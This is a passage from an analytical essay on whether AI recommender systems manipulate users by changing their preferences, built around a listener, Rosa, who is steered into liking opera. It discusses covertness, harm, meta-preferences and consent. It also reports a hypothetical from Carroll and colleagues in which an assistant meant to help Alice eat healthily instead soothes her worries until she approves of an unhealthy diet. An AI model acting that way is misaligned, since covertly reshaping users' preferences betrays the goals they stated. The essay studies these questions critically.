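Covertness depends on what the affected person knows. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. Visitors can see that the teaser is an ad and presumably know it is meant to get clicks, but they probably do not know that the system chose it to make them curious about a later ad. Whether the teaser is covert depends on which of these facts matters, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context. Asking people what they noticed is an imperfect test, since they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests.

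Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The claim about coercion seems too strong. They also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and a visitor who recognises and resents a teaser can still ignore it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

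Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition of harm: an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Someone who enjoys the game is better off for having seen the teaser, but someone who loses sleep over it may not be. When a person's taste has changed, the answer still depends on which preferences are used, since Rosa is better off by her new preferences and worse off by her old ones.

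Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning would then count as manipulative, even if its students had asked for that.

### Can Rosa's new taste justify the recommendations?

The usual defence of recommenders is that they give people what they prefer. According to *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026), this is the dominant account in research, which holds that systems estimate users' preferences in order to recommend items that are good for them. The usual tests rely on measures of behaviour, such as click-through rates. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that such measures treat what users do as the truth about how satisfied they are.

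This defence works well when tastes are stable. If Rosa had always been someone who would love opera on first hearing, the service would have helped her find it. But she disliked the first three operas, and satisfying her preferences could mean playing folk or playing opera.

Khosrowi and Beck reject the defence as it stands. They argue that recommender research lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They also question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. In Rosa's case, a log showing that she listened to opera every evening would look like evidence of a correct prediction, even though the service had made the prediction come true.

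Their objection removes a justification for the service's choices, but it doesn't show that those choices made Rosa worse off. A preference isn't worthless just because something outside the person produced it. People get many of their tastes from parents, teachers and friends, and few would dismiss a love of opera because it came from a grandmother. The service's role is still a reason to examine how Rosa's taste changed, because an objective based on listening time would have rewarded a harmful taste just as well.

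Rosa may also have wanted to change. Carroll and colleagues note that someone could ask a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics, and Rosa could similarly have asked for help getting into unfamiliar music. Her score of −5 describes how she feels about hearing an opera, not about coming to like opera. If the old Rosa valued a new taste at 250 points, she would score the opera programme at −100 + 250 = 150, against 100 for folk. Both Rosas would then prefer opera, and the agreement standard would allow the opera programme.

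The 2024 framework cannot express this directly, because its reward functions score actions and states but not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences. This would help only if the service knew what Rosa had agreed to. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can influence who people are as well as what they do, and someone who asks for new music may not be agreeing to a change in who they are.

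One could instead judge the system by Rosa's considered approval. This gives less weight to impulsive clicks, but her considered view may depend on the occasion. In an example from Shirali, someone wants calm music while working, when a favourite singer would be distracting, but wants that singer while relaxing. A service that asked for preferences only during working hours would learn never to play the singer.

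It also matters whether Rosa gives her approval before or after the change. She may refuse beforehand because she cannot imagine enjoying opera, but if she approves afterwards, she is judging by the taste the service gave her. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice comes to sincerely approve of her unhealthy diet, although it might have horrified her before.

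Some philosophers appeal to what a person would want if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. An ideally informed Rosa would not have to be converted to opera to know what it is like to love it. But nobody can ask this ideal Rosa what she wants, so designers would have to guess.

Before recommending opera, a service could ask the real Rosa whether she wants help acquiring new tastes. Later, it could explain what it did and ask whether she approves. This works well if she says yes both times. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of question, but warn that platforms may profit from ignoring the answers and that following some stated wishes may be unethical.

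If Rosa says no beforehand and is delighted afterwards, the company still has to decide which answer counts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) similarly argues that designers have no value-neutral procedure for combining the preferences of different people. A good reason to respect the earlier refusal is that otherwise a company could justify any change by changing users thoroughly enough that they approve of it afterwards. But respecting it would keep some people from discovering music they would have loved.
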